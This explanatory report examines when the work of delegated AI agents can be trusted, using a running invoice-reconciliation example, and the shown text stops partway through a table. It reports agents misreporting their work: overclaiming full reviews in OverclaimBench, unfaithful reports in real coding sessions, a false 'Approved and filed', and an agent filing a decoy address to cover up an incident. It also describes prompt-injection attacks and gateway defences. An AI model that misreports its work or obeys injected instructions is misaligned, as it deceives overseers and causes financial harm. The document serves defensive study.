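# Whether to Trust the Work of Delegated AI Agents

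## Delegation between AI agents and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a task over many steps, using tools that read or change things outside the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out, and the outcome returns to the model as new input, until the task ends. The tools may run code, query a database, send an email or message other agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mentions this last ability in its working definition of an agent. An agent can use such messages to give another agent work.

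The person or agent that hands over a task is the *delegator*, and the agent that takes it on is the *delegatee*. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation is more than dividing up a task, because it also transfers authority and responsibility. The *receiving system* is whatever decides whether to accept the delegatee's work. It may be the delegator, or it may be a database or payment program that never dealt with the delegatee.

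The model is only one part of an agent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole configuration as S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment it acts in, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing the harness can change the results even when the model stays the same, so a good record in one configuration does not automatically carry over to another.

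### How one agent hands work to another

In the most common arrangement, an orchestrator agent splits a task, starts a subagent for each part and combines their results. Coding tools already work this way. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose outside coding, though their agents did come into contact by accident in documents, calendars and codebases. The largest teams have since become much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while working from a shared database.

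Agents can also deal with each other as peers, with no one in charge. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals.

The delegatee may also belong to another organization. The main standard for such delegation is Agent2Agent (A2A), which more than 150 organizations support. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, explains the exchange. The outside agent publishes a card that lists its skills and how to reach it. The delegator sends a message, and the outside agent usually opens a task with an identifier. The task then moves through states such as "submitted" and "working" until it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The outside agent itself sets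 the state to "completed", and it returns the product as an "artifact". A2A treats the outside agent as opaque, so the delegator can't see its tools, memory, model or plan.

An agent that has been delegated a task can delegate part of it to another agent, forming a *delegation chain*. If agent A delegates to B and B to C, A usually has no agreement with C and cannot inspect C's work, so A depends on B to inspect it. Each handover also restates the task, which can change it. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organizations. Price ceilings, renewal caps and approval requirements were sometimes lost or loosened before the task reached the agent that carried it out. No agent in those runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. This held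 for every model and harness in the study, which classifies failures but does not estimate how often each kind occurs. An error that enters a chain is therefore likely to be passed along unless the surrounding system checks the agents' claims.

### Shared state

*Shared state* is data that more than one agent reads or changes, such as files, database tables, accounts, and common memory. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) distinguishes it from an agent's working context by who can change the data. Only the agent itself can directly change its working context, but any agent can change the environment by writing to it. By that test, an agent's mailbox is also shared, since other agents write to it.

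Another risk is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads as data, such as a web page or an invoice, so that the agent carries them out. The danger is greatest when the agent has permissions an attacker could use. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, cites two sets of experiments in which text returned by tools hijacked such agents during ordinary email, banking and travel tasks.

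### A thousand invoices

In a hypothetical example, a furniture maker's purchasing agent asks an accounting firm's agent to reconcile 1,000 supplier invoices. The accounting agent must compare each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, enter the amount owed in the furniture maker's payments ledger, and mark the row "approved" or "disputed". Other agents use the same ledger, including a payment agent that pays every approved, unpaid invoice at 18:00.

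Late in the morning the task comes back as "completed", with a short work report: 1,000 invoices reconciled, 968 approved, 32 disputed.

Suppose first that one result is wrong. Invoice 417 bills 1,200 hinges at €8.50 each, for a total of €10,200. The warehouse received only 1,020, so the company owes €8,670. The ledger lists €10,200 as approved, and at 18:00 the company overpays by €1,530. The ledger is working correctly as a database, since it holds exactly what the agent entered.

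Now suppose all 1,000 amounts are right. The outside agent copies the whole ledger at 9:00, fills in its copy, and writes it back at 11:00. At 10:00, the payment agent pays twelve urgent invoices from an earlier batch, worth €48,000 in total, and marks them as paid. The 9:00 copy doesn't contain those marks, so writing it back erases them, which database engineers call a lost update. At 18:00, the company pays the €48,000 again. A reviewer who compares all 1,000 invoices with their documents will find no mistake, because the twelve damaged rows belong to the earlier batch.

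### What the receiving system has to establish

"Can this agent be trusted?" runs together six questions, and an answer to one of them settles very little about the others.

| Question | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Identity | Does the message come from the accounting firm's agent, acting for that firm? |
| Authority | May that agent read these invoices and write to these ledger rows? |
| Competence | Does this agent, as now configured, reconcile invoices of this kind correctly? |
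| Execution | Did it open and compare all 1,000 invoices? |
| Correctness | Is each amount in the ledger the amount the company owes? |
| State of shared data | Does the ledger still hold everything the other agents recorded? |

Logins and permissions deal with identity and authority. Zhu and Cai are blunt about their limits. A signature on an agent's list of skills protects the list from tampering but doesn't show that the agent has those skills, and a task marked "completed" may not have produced the result the delegator wanted.

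A competent agent can also make mistakes. One that handles 999 of 1,000 invoices correctly is very good at the job but still gets one wrong. Less obviously, an agent can give mostly correct answers without doing the work. If about 970 of the invoices are in order, an agent that approves them all without opening any will be right about 97% of the time, and a reviewer who samples ten has roughly a three-in-four chance of finding no errors.

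Shekkizhar and colleagues separated their scoring in a similar way. They recorded what happened in each agent's environment, whether the final document was correct, and how each agent behaved toward the party it represented. The scores diverged in one dispute over a service contract. Both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed a confidential account of what caused the outage. In a contract negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed" when no approval record existed at the expected location.

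### Where the wrong figure could come from

The €10,200 on invoice 417 has several possible explanations. The agent may have misread 1,020 as 1,200 in the delivery record. It may have taken "reconcile" to mean a comparison with the purchase order alone. The supplier may have hidden a line in the invoice telling any AI reader to treat the delivery as complete. Or the warehouse may have corrected its count from 1,200 to 1,020 just after the agent read it, in which case nobody made a mistake. The ledger row would look the same in each case, but the remedies would be very different.

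An agent may lack the ability to do the work, and long editing jobs show this most plainly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on simulated workflows in 52 professional fields, from programming to music notation. The best, which were the leading models of early 2026, had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. Stronger models have come out since, so the percentage is probably out of date. The errors were few, severe and silent, and they accumulated, which matters more for a ledger than the percentage does.

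An agent that is capable of a task may misunderstand it and do something else. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot gives a booking agent an accurate summary that lacks a departure airport, and the booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. The contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Such failures seem to be common. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and attributed about 42% of failures to specification and system design and about 37% to misalignment between agents. Both categories include more than misread instructions, and the percentages don't show how often tasks failed.

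**Malice or compromise.** A delegatee may work for someone who means harm, or prompt injection may compromise an honest operator's agent. Tomašev and colleagues list what a hostile delegatee could do, including returning subtly corrupted data or completing the task correctly but hiding a backdoor in the result. Private instructions can be enough to make an agent deceive others. In one of the security scenarios that Shekkizhar's team ran, an agent instructed to cover up an incident filed a decoy address even after receiving proof of which machine the attacker had used.

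**Interference.** Agents that each act correctly can still produce a wrong outcome together. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case measured on a live computing cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty software version. Another had to set up a trial copy of one service, using the version that service was running. The repairing agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the cluster now had a trial copy of the faulty version, ready to receive live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have been sound.

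A more capable model will misread fewer delivery records, but there is less reason to expect it to prevent interference. *Global Coherence* (2026) works out exact conditions for failures of this kind. In the studies behind it, changing how the models ran inference did not remove the failures, but making something responsible for the missing state did.

Tomašev and colleagues note that delegated work is opaque, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether a failure comes from incompetence or malice. Shekkizhar's team encountered this problem when some agents stated that a document was "not provided", although another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. Without the environment's logs, an observer could not distinguish that from a lie.

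### Why some tasks need less trust than others

Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that a delegatee can carry out a task in line with its explicit constraints and implicit intent. How much trust a task requires depends heavily on two of its properties.

*Verifiability* is how difficult it is to check the outcome and how many resources the check takes. If the check is easy and reliable, the delegator can hand the work to almost anyone. The Fermat proof is easy to verify because a program can check a formal proof line by line. As long as the proof states the right theorem, accepting it does not require trusting any of the 1,000 agents that worked on it. Open-ended research is very hard to verify, so it calls for either a highly trusted delegatee or resource-intensive oversight.

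*Reversibility* is the degree to which someone can undo a task's effects. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it is not. For irreversible tasks, the paper recommends stricter "liability firebreaks", points in a chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and get new authority from the human principal. If a reversible step fails, the system can give it to another agent, but if the step is irreversible and critical, the system should stop or call a person.

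Being able to check and undo an agent's work matters because a bad result does lasting harm only if it passes the check and nobody can undo it afterwards. The person delegating has to rely on trust for the remaining risk. Undoing also depends on checking, since someone has to notice an error before they can reverse it.

In the invoice case, verifiability is moderate. Anyone can check row 417 by comparing three documents, but checking every row that way takes about as much work as the original task. The paper gives flagging a database entry as an example of a reversible action, and marking an invoice "approved" is reversible until 18:00, when the payment agent acts on it. After that, the company has to ask the supplier for its money back. So whether a change to shared state is reversible depends on who else reads it and how soon, which the agent making the change may have no way to find out.

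For work that is hard to check, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition," which means splitting a task until each piece is small enough to verify, and only then delegating it. This would help with invoice 417 but not with the twelve erased payments, because every piece of the delegated task was correct and the damage happened outside them.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare so far. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface in late 2025 and early 2026 and had Claude classify them. About 8,000 (0.8%) looked irreversible. Of all the calls sampled, about 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Nearly half were for software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, while finance made up no more than a few percent. The study also had to judge each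 call in isolation, so it would probably have counted marking an invoice "approved" as reversible, even if a payment agent then paid the invoice.

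## What authentication and access control prove, and what they do not

When the accounting agent tries to write €10,200 into row 417, the ledger can first use *authentication* to establish which agent is making the request and for whom. It can then use *access control*, also called authorization, to determine which operations that agent may perform on which resources. Companies have long used both for human users and ordinary programs. Both are harder to apply to agents, because an agent acts with a person's authority but chooses its own steps, and it may hand part of the job to another agent.

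### An authenticated delegation, step by step

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say a service should be able to verify that a request comes from an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. Their design builds on OAuth 2.0, the protocol used when an app requests permission to read a user's calendar, and on OpenID Connect, which adds logins to OAuth.

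Suppose the furniture maker's finance manager wants the purchasing agent to deal with the month's invoices. The manager logs in to an identity provider and receives an ID token, the kind of signed data that everyday web logins produce. The agent has its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits. The manager registers the agent with the identity provider, so that other services can look it up, and then signs a *delegation token* that authorizes the agent to act for the manager. The delegation token is tied to one user and one agent because it refers to both of their tokens, for example by including a cryptographic hash of each. It also includes an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the manager has revoked it.

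The delegation token can also state a *scope*, which limits what the agent may do. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("reconcile these invoices") from limits on resources ("write to the amount and status columns of these 1,000 rows"). Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably, but an open-ended task is hard to express as a list of operations. Plain-language permissions are easier to write, but a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. The paper concludes that such permissions are too unreliable to use alone and recommends that a language model translate the user's instructions into formal resource rules, which the user then reviews.

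Resource limits would have prevented the erasure of the twelve payment records in the invoice example. If the accounting agent's scope had covered only its own 1,000 rows, the ledger would have blocked it from writing back the whole table.

The purchasing agent now hands the reconciliation to the accounting agent, which needs less authority than the purchasing agent has. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives an exact rule for this narrowing. A scope is S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the prohibited combinations of actions. At a handover, software outside the models combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the delegatee's role:

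S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The delegatee gets only the permissions that appear in both the delegating agent's scope and the scope of its own role, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. If the purchasing agent may read, write and send email, but the accounting role includes only reading and writing, the accounting agent can't send email. Budgets, such as a maximum number of irreversible actions, also pass down the chain, and whatever earlier agents have used counts against them. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach under these rules never grows from one handover to the next, but it may stay the same size, so someone still has to define narrow roles.

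Finally, the accounting agent asks to write to row 417. The ledger verifies the signatures, confirms that the delegation is still valid, and compares the request with the scope. The row is in the batch and the agent may write amounts there, so the ledger accepts the write.

### What the current protocols require

A2A, the standard for delegation between organizations, covers part of this. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to reject requests with missing or invalid credentials and to refuse operations the client lacks permission for, without revealing whether the resource exists. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that these checks apply to every operation, including reading or canceling a task. But whoever runs the server sets the rules. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that agents obtain their credentials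 outside the protocol.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 28 revision, makes authorization optional. When a web-based server uses it, the server typically refuses an agent's first request and lists the permissions needed. The agent's software sends the user to an authorization server, the user approves, and the software receives a token for that MCP server, which must check that the token is meant for it. If the agent later needs more access, its software should request a new token that combines the earlier permissions with the new ones. An agent's authority can therefore widen during a long task, even if it narrows at each handover.

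Neither protocol settles how authority should pass along a delegation chain. According to an article published by O'Reilly, when agent A delegates to B and B to C, the later agents usually either reuse A's token, which gives them too much access, or have no token, which leaves their authority unrecorded. The article's author is developing a token format for this problem and so has a stake in it, but *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), from the security company Tigera, also lists delegation among the things MCP leaves to its users. An OAuth extension called Token Exchange can record who acted for whom, though according to Muruaga it does not compute a narrower scope at each step. The IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) proposes a way to carry delegation chains in OAuth tokens, but it is a working draft.

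An agent's credential can also leave out limits that were in the policy the user approved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the system issues a credential that grants permission to send mail without specifying either. The mail service can validate this credential correctly and still let the agent send something else to Bob.

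### Why permission does not imply correctness

Suppose that every part of this system works and no limit gets lost. A basic permission rule takes three inputs: an agent, an operation and a resource. For the disputed row, it answers

Permit(accounting agent, write amount, row 417) = yes.

The authentication and access checks do not use the payment amount, so they give the same result for €10,200 and €8,670. A payment is correct if it meets the specification, which here is to pay for the hinges that arrived. Only €8,670 does, and the checks cannot show this. Stronger authentication would only make it more certain which agent wrote the wrong amount, which could help the company recover the €1,530 it overpaid.

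An unauthorized entry can also be correct, as it would be if an intruder broke into the ledger and changed row 417 to €8,670. Similarly, Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can exceed its authority while successfully completing a task.

An authorized agent can make a wrong entry without an attacker's involvement. Reid and colleagues note that language-model agents tend to fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and misstate their confidence. An agent can do all of this with a valid token and within its scope. *Bounded Agents* controls the authority an agent can use but does not judge whether a permitted action is the right one, a limit Muruaga accepts.

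### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Prompt injection can turn an agent into one. The hinge supplier cannot write to the furniture maker's ledger, but if the accounting agent follows an instruction hidden in the invoice, it writes the supplier's preferred amount there, and the ledger receives a permitted request from an authenticated agent. Muruaga cites a competition in which attackers got all 13 leading models tested to follow planted instructions, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% over 272,000 attacks.

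The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guards against a narrower form of the problem, in which an attacker exploits a server that sits between an agent and other services. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server to accept tokens meant for another service or to pass on the tokens it receives. A server that calls another service must use a separate token for it. Certain intermediary servers must also get the user's consent for each new client. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, says the July revision turned lessons from earlier failures of this sort into firm requirements. These rules stop a token from working at the wrong service, but they don't stop the accounting agent from using a valid token at the right service for a bad reason.

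A confused deputy can also arise from a sensible division of permissions. In the O'Reilly article's example, a payer asks a bookkeeper agent for a payment, and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to make it. Only the banking agent needs permission to move money, and it needs to check only that the request came from an authorized bookkeeper. The furniture maker similarly gives its accounting agent no access to the bank. But the payment agent pays every approved row at 18:00, so permission to write "approved" in the ledger is in practice permission to spend the company's money, which a review of access to the bank account would not reveal.

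### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to email outsiders. Each permission may be reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent leak the documents. A system that evaluates every request separately will allow both steps.

*Bounded Agents* addresses this by placing a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway keeps a history of each session. Before every action, it checks the agent's identity and place in the chain, and checks the action against the agent's scope, its remaining budgets and the list of prohibited combinations. It also checks that the action is tied to the current task and policy version, has a single-use approval if it is high-impact, can be recorded by the system, and fits the purpose declared at the start. The gateway denies the action if any check fails.

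Muruaga tested the design on the assumption that an attacker already controls the model. The test used 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. In each, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one. The gateway cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records or bookings.

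On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts at data theft, but 60.4% of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded. Those attacks needed only one action, and it was within the agent's scope. The protection against theft also depended on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, the success rate for data theft rose to 39.9%.

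In the AgentDojo test, 18 attacks got past the gateway. Fourteen of them used the same type of action as the user's own task, so the gateway could not distinguish the attacks from the task. Two of those 14 altered a scheduled bank transaction. A wrong amount in row 417 would also get through, because writing amounts is the accounting agent's job.

The gateway also lowered the completion rate for legitimate user tasks, by 13.9 percentage points under the strict setting and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. It keeps no information from earlier sessions, so an attacker can read a document in one session and send it in the next. All the benchmarks were synthetic, and the design's performance in a working company is still unknown.

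### From approval to effect

Even a correct decision to allow an action can lead to the wrong effect, because time passes between the decision and the action. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment. A compromised component could change the recipient just before the email goes out. Or the email could go out as approved but the confirmation could get lost, so the agent sends the email again.

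AID-Guard keeps the approval active until the outcome is known. Just before the action takes effect, the system checks that the request exactly matches what the user approved and that the relevant data at the provider (here, the email service) has not changed. If the provider's response is lost, the approval stays reserved and the agent can't get a replacement. The system releases the approval, or issues a single replacement, only after it has confirmed that the first request had no effect and ensured that the provider will reject that request if it arrives late. One approval can therefore produce at most one effect. This works only if the provider can report final outcomes and permanently cancel a request, and not all providers can.

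In all 210 trials with the test version of Stripe, a payment service, AID-Guard produced the results that Tong and colleagues had specified in advance. In 40 further trials with Stripe and the email service Resend, it canceled a request and replaced it without causing a duplicate. When an attacker had full control of the agent, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. The unoptimized prototype was slow, however, and the median request took 6.8 seconds instead of 2.9.

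Withdrawing permission has a similar timing problem. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential can stop its future requests but does not cancel one that a service has already received. If the finance manager revokes the payment agent's access at 18:01, the €10,200 may already be on its way.

For the furniture maker, AID-Guard would be most useful against double payment. If the company kept a separate record of approvals, each allowing one payment per invoice, the payment agent would find at 18:00 that the approvals for the twelve urgent invoices had already been used. It would refuse to pay the €48,000 again, even though the ledger no longer listed those invoices as paid. For invoice 417, the system would also make sure that the supplier received the approved €10,200 exactly once.

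### Whether finer rules can close the gap

One could reply that the permission rule for row 417 was too crude. Zhou and Zhang survey systems that examine the values in a request, the order of earlier actions and the remaining budget, as well as the agent, operation and resource. Such rules can enforce limits that no single agent could see for itself. For example, if a user wants one item and two purchasing agents each have permission to buy one, both can obey their own limits and the user ends up with two. A shared record prevents this if each agent checks the remaining quantity and reserves the item in one indivisible step.

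To enforce such rules, a system needs a reliable memory of who granted what to whom, because a list of current permissions isn't enough. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations in which an agent may export some data. In the first, its permission comes entirely from a manager's agent. In the second, it also has a separate grant from the organization. The current permissions are identical, but if the organization revokes the manager's agent's grant, the export must stop in the first situation and may continue in the second. Choi and colleagues prove that in the worst case the memory required grows with the square of the number of agents, whereas without revocation it grows only in proportion to their number.

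They also tested four language models on 16 pairs of such cases. Given only a short extract of the event history, the models answered at most two pairs correctly. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, the models got 15 or 16 right. Authorization history therefore belongs in a trusted record outside the model.

With a good record and carefully written rules, a company can prevent double payments, overspending and writes outside the batch without anyone knowing what a particular invoice should cost. Checking the amount on invoice 417 does require that knowledge, as the following rules show, each stricter than the one before.

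| Rule for the amount in row 417 | Number of amounts allowed |
|---|---|
| The agent may write any amount | No limit |
| From zero to the invoice total of €10,200, in whole cents | 1,020,001 |
| As above, and payment for a whole number of hinges at €8.50 | 1,201 |
| Number of hinges received × €8.50 | 1 |

The wrong amount passes every rule except the last, which catches it because it already contains the right amount or a way to calculate it from a reliable delivery count. If the company has such a count for every invoice, it should use that rule, but then the rule does the reconciliation and the agent has nothing left to decide. The agent is useful for invoices where the delivery note has a handwritten correction or the supplier has promised to replace missing parts, because no one can put the right amount in a rule until someone has reconciled the invoice.

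Better enforcement would not help. Zhou and Zhang's condition for faithful enforcement is that the system allows only effects that the approved policy permits. If the policy permits any amount up to the invoice total, it permits €10,200, and a system that enforces the policy perfectly will allow that amount.

In one AID-Guard experiment, Tong and colleagues tested rules that do specify exact values. They took the approved actions and arguments from the benchmark's own model solutions, so the right values were available in advance. No attack succeeded, but one model completed only 20 of 48 harmless tasks, down from 41 without protection, and another completed 25, down from 42. Of the 38 failures they examined on tasks that had succeeded without protection, 33 involved a call to a permitted function with arguments that didn't match the approved ones. In a later run, looser rules that allowed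 a range of values and up to three uses raised the number of completed tasks from 12 to 22 for one model and from 17 to 26 for the other, still with no successful attacks. Looser rules let an agent complete more tasks because it can choose values itself, which also means it can choose wrong ones.

A company could instead require a person to approve every amount above €10,000. That rule would apply to invoice 417, but the person would still have to look up the delivery record, because the request shows only a permitted agent and a plausible amount. South and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start granting them without proper review.

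## How reliable agents' reports of their own work are

The furniture maker can't use permission checks to determine whether €10,200 is the right amount for row 417. It does have the accounting agent's *work report*, the agent's account of what it did and found. When the agent belongs to another organization, the company may have little else to go on, because A2A hides the agent's inner workings.

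People also rely on reports when they could look further. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers now often hand over a task and come back to a report without having followed the steps. An agent that resumes the job in a new session depends on the same kind of record. If the first reader misses a false statement, later readers may never check it, because they continue from the report without retracing the work.

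### False reports and wrong results

An agent can report its work truthfully and still get a result wrong. Suppose the accounting agent opens all 1,000 invoices, compares each with its documents and misreads the delivery record for row 417. It can truthfully report that it compared 1,000 invoices, even though its result for that row is wrong.

A reviewer can check the result by comparing the ledger with the invoices and delivery records, and can check the agent's report by comparing it with the *execution trace*, the record of messages, tool calls and tool results produced during the task. If the agent reports having read a file and the trace contains nothing from that file, the report is false. The agent may have lost track of a long job, or it may have learned in training that confident reports earn high scores. The comparison doesn't show which, so false reports can't all be counted as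 lies.

### OverclaimBench

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) based a test called OverclaimBench on this comparison. They gave agents five review tasks, each with a known set of files and a few planted defects.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
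| Review the configuration of a cloud system | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief | 519 | 3 |

The tasks were long but feasible. Smyth and colleagues did not break any tools or withhold any files, and their prompts asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. For the proprietary models, they also confirmed that each set of files fitted within the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

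They tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each run in its maker's command-line tool. The other four were open-weight models run in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure which files an agent had read, software searched each trace for lines of text that occur in only one of the files. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of these lines from it appeared in a tool's output, but its filename alone did not count. This measure is generous, because an agent that sees one line of a long file gets credit for the whole file.

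Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared what each agent delivered with the list of files it had and had not touched, and sorted the 774 incomplete reviews by what the agent had disclosed.

| What the agent reported | Incomplete reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It had reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
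| It had not reviewed everything | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. They make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews and about 55% of all runs. The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them. An agent can also cut the job short and still report honestly. In another run, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

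Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The misses happened mostly because the agents hadn't read the evidence, not because they made a false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and only 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%. This is probably in part because an unusually high share of these admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. But someone who reads an honest report at least knows that the review is incomplete.

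Even when an agent truthfully reports that it touched every file, it may have missed defects, since agents that did so missed 32.4% of them. Some only skimmed, and 17.8% of these runs covered less than half of the lines. Others read the defective passage but missed the problem. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form, yet reported a line-by-line check. A trace can show that the text entered the model's context, but not that the model checked it as written.

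Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of connected files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model, or Anthropic's models as a group, look worse. Using a model as judge seems a smaller problem, although repeating its judgments tested only its consistency, not its accuracy. The judge assessed each incomplete review eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or just said nothing about it.

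Smyth and colleagues suspect that agents overclaim because training rewards the appearance of finished work. On an easy task, an agent that reports success has usually done the work. A long task takes much more effort to complete but no more effort to report as complete, and a grader who sees only the final answer may prefer a confident report to an honest account of the gaps. They did not test this explanation. After its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is newer than the models in the test, is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

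### When subagents do the reading

An orchestrator can divide a long review among subagents, each with fewer files to read. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran a separate experiment with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. They required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600, leaving the tasks otherwise unchanged.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
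| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

More reviews were complete when subagents did the reading, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. Honest admissions of gaps also fell, from 66 to 12. A report with no stated gaps is therefore more likely to describe a complete review if subagents did the reading, but if the review is incomplete, the report will almost never mention it. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose because of the Claude models, since the GPT models were already near 100%.

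The experiment pools what all the agents in a run read, so it doesn't show which agent introduced a false claim. A subagent may have told the orchestrator that it had read files it skipped, or the orchestrator may have assumed that the subagent had completed its assigned task.

In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as quoted by Smyth and colleagues. The *System Card* (2026) also describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In a delegation chain, the two problems can compound, so that a subagent's guess reaches the user presented as a finding. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which Smyth and colleagues also cite, lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors seen in coding work.

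An orchestrator can do better by checking its subagents' findings. In one release review, Claude Fable 5 divided all 221 files among six subagents and reported that it checked every serious finding against the source code. It found all four defects. It could do this because it had access to the same files as its subagents, but an agent dealing with another company often won't have that access.

### Reports in everyday coding work

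OverclaimBench used tasks that researchers designed. Yang and colleagues looked for similar problems in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software projects. They sampled one report per session and compared the claims in 435 reports with the preceding traces. One author labeled the claims and another verified the labels. A claim counted as *unfaithful* if it contradicted the trace or went beyond what the trace established.

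Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left a claim unresolved when the trace lacked enough evidence. The share isn't directly comparable with OverclaimBench's 55%, which comes from harder tasks and also counts failing to mention a gap. The 37.24% figure also may not hold for corporate software, because SWE-chat covers only developers who agreed to publish their logs.

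Yang and colleagues used a different set of 339 claims from SWE-chat to study what kinds of false claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem, so the set leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
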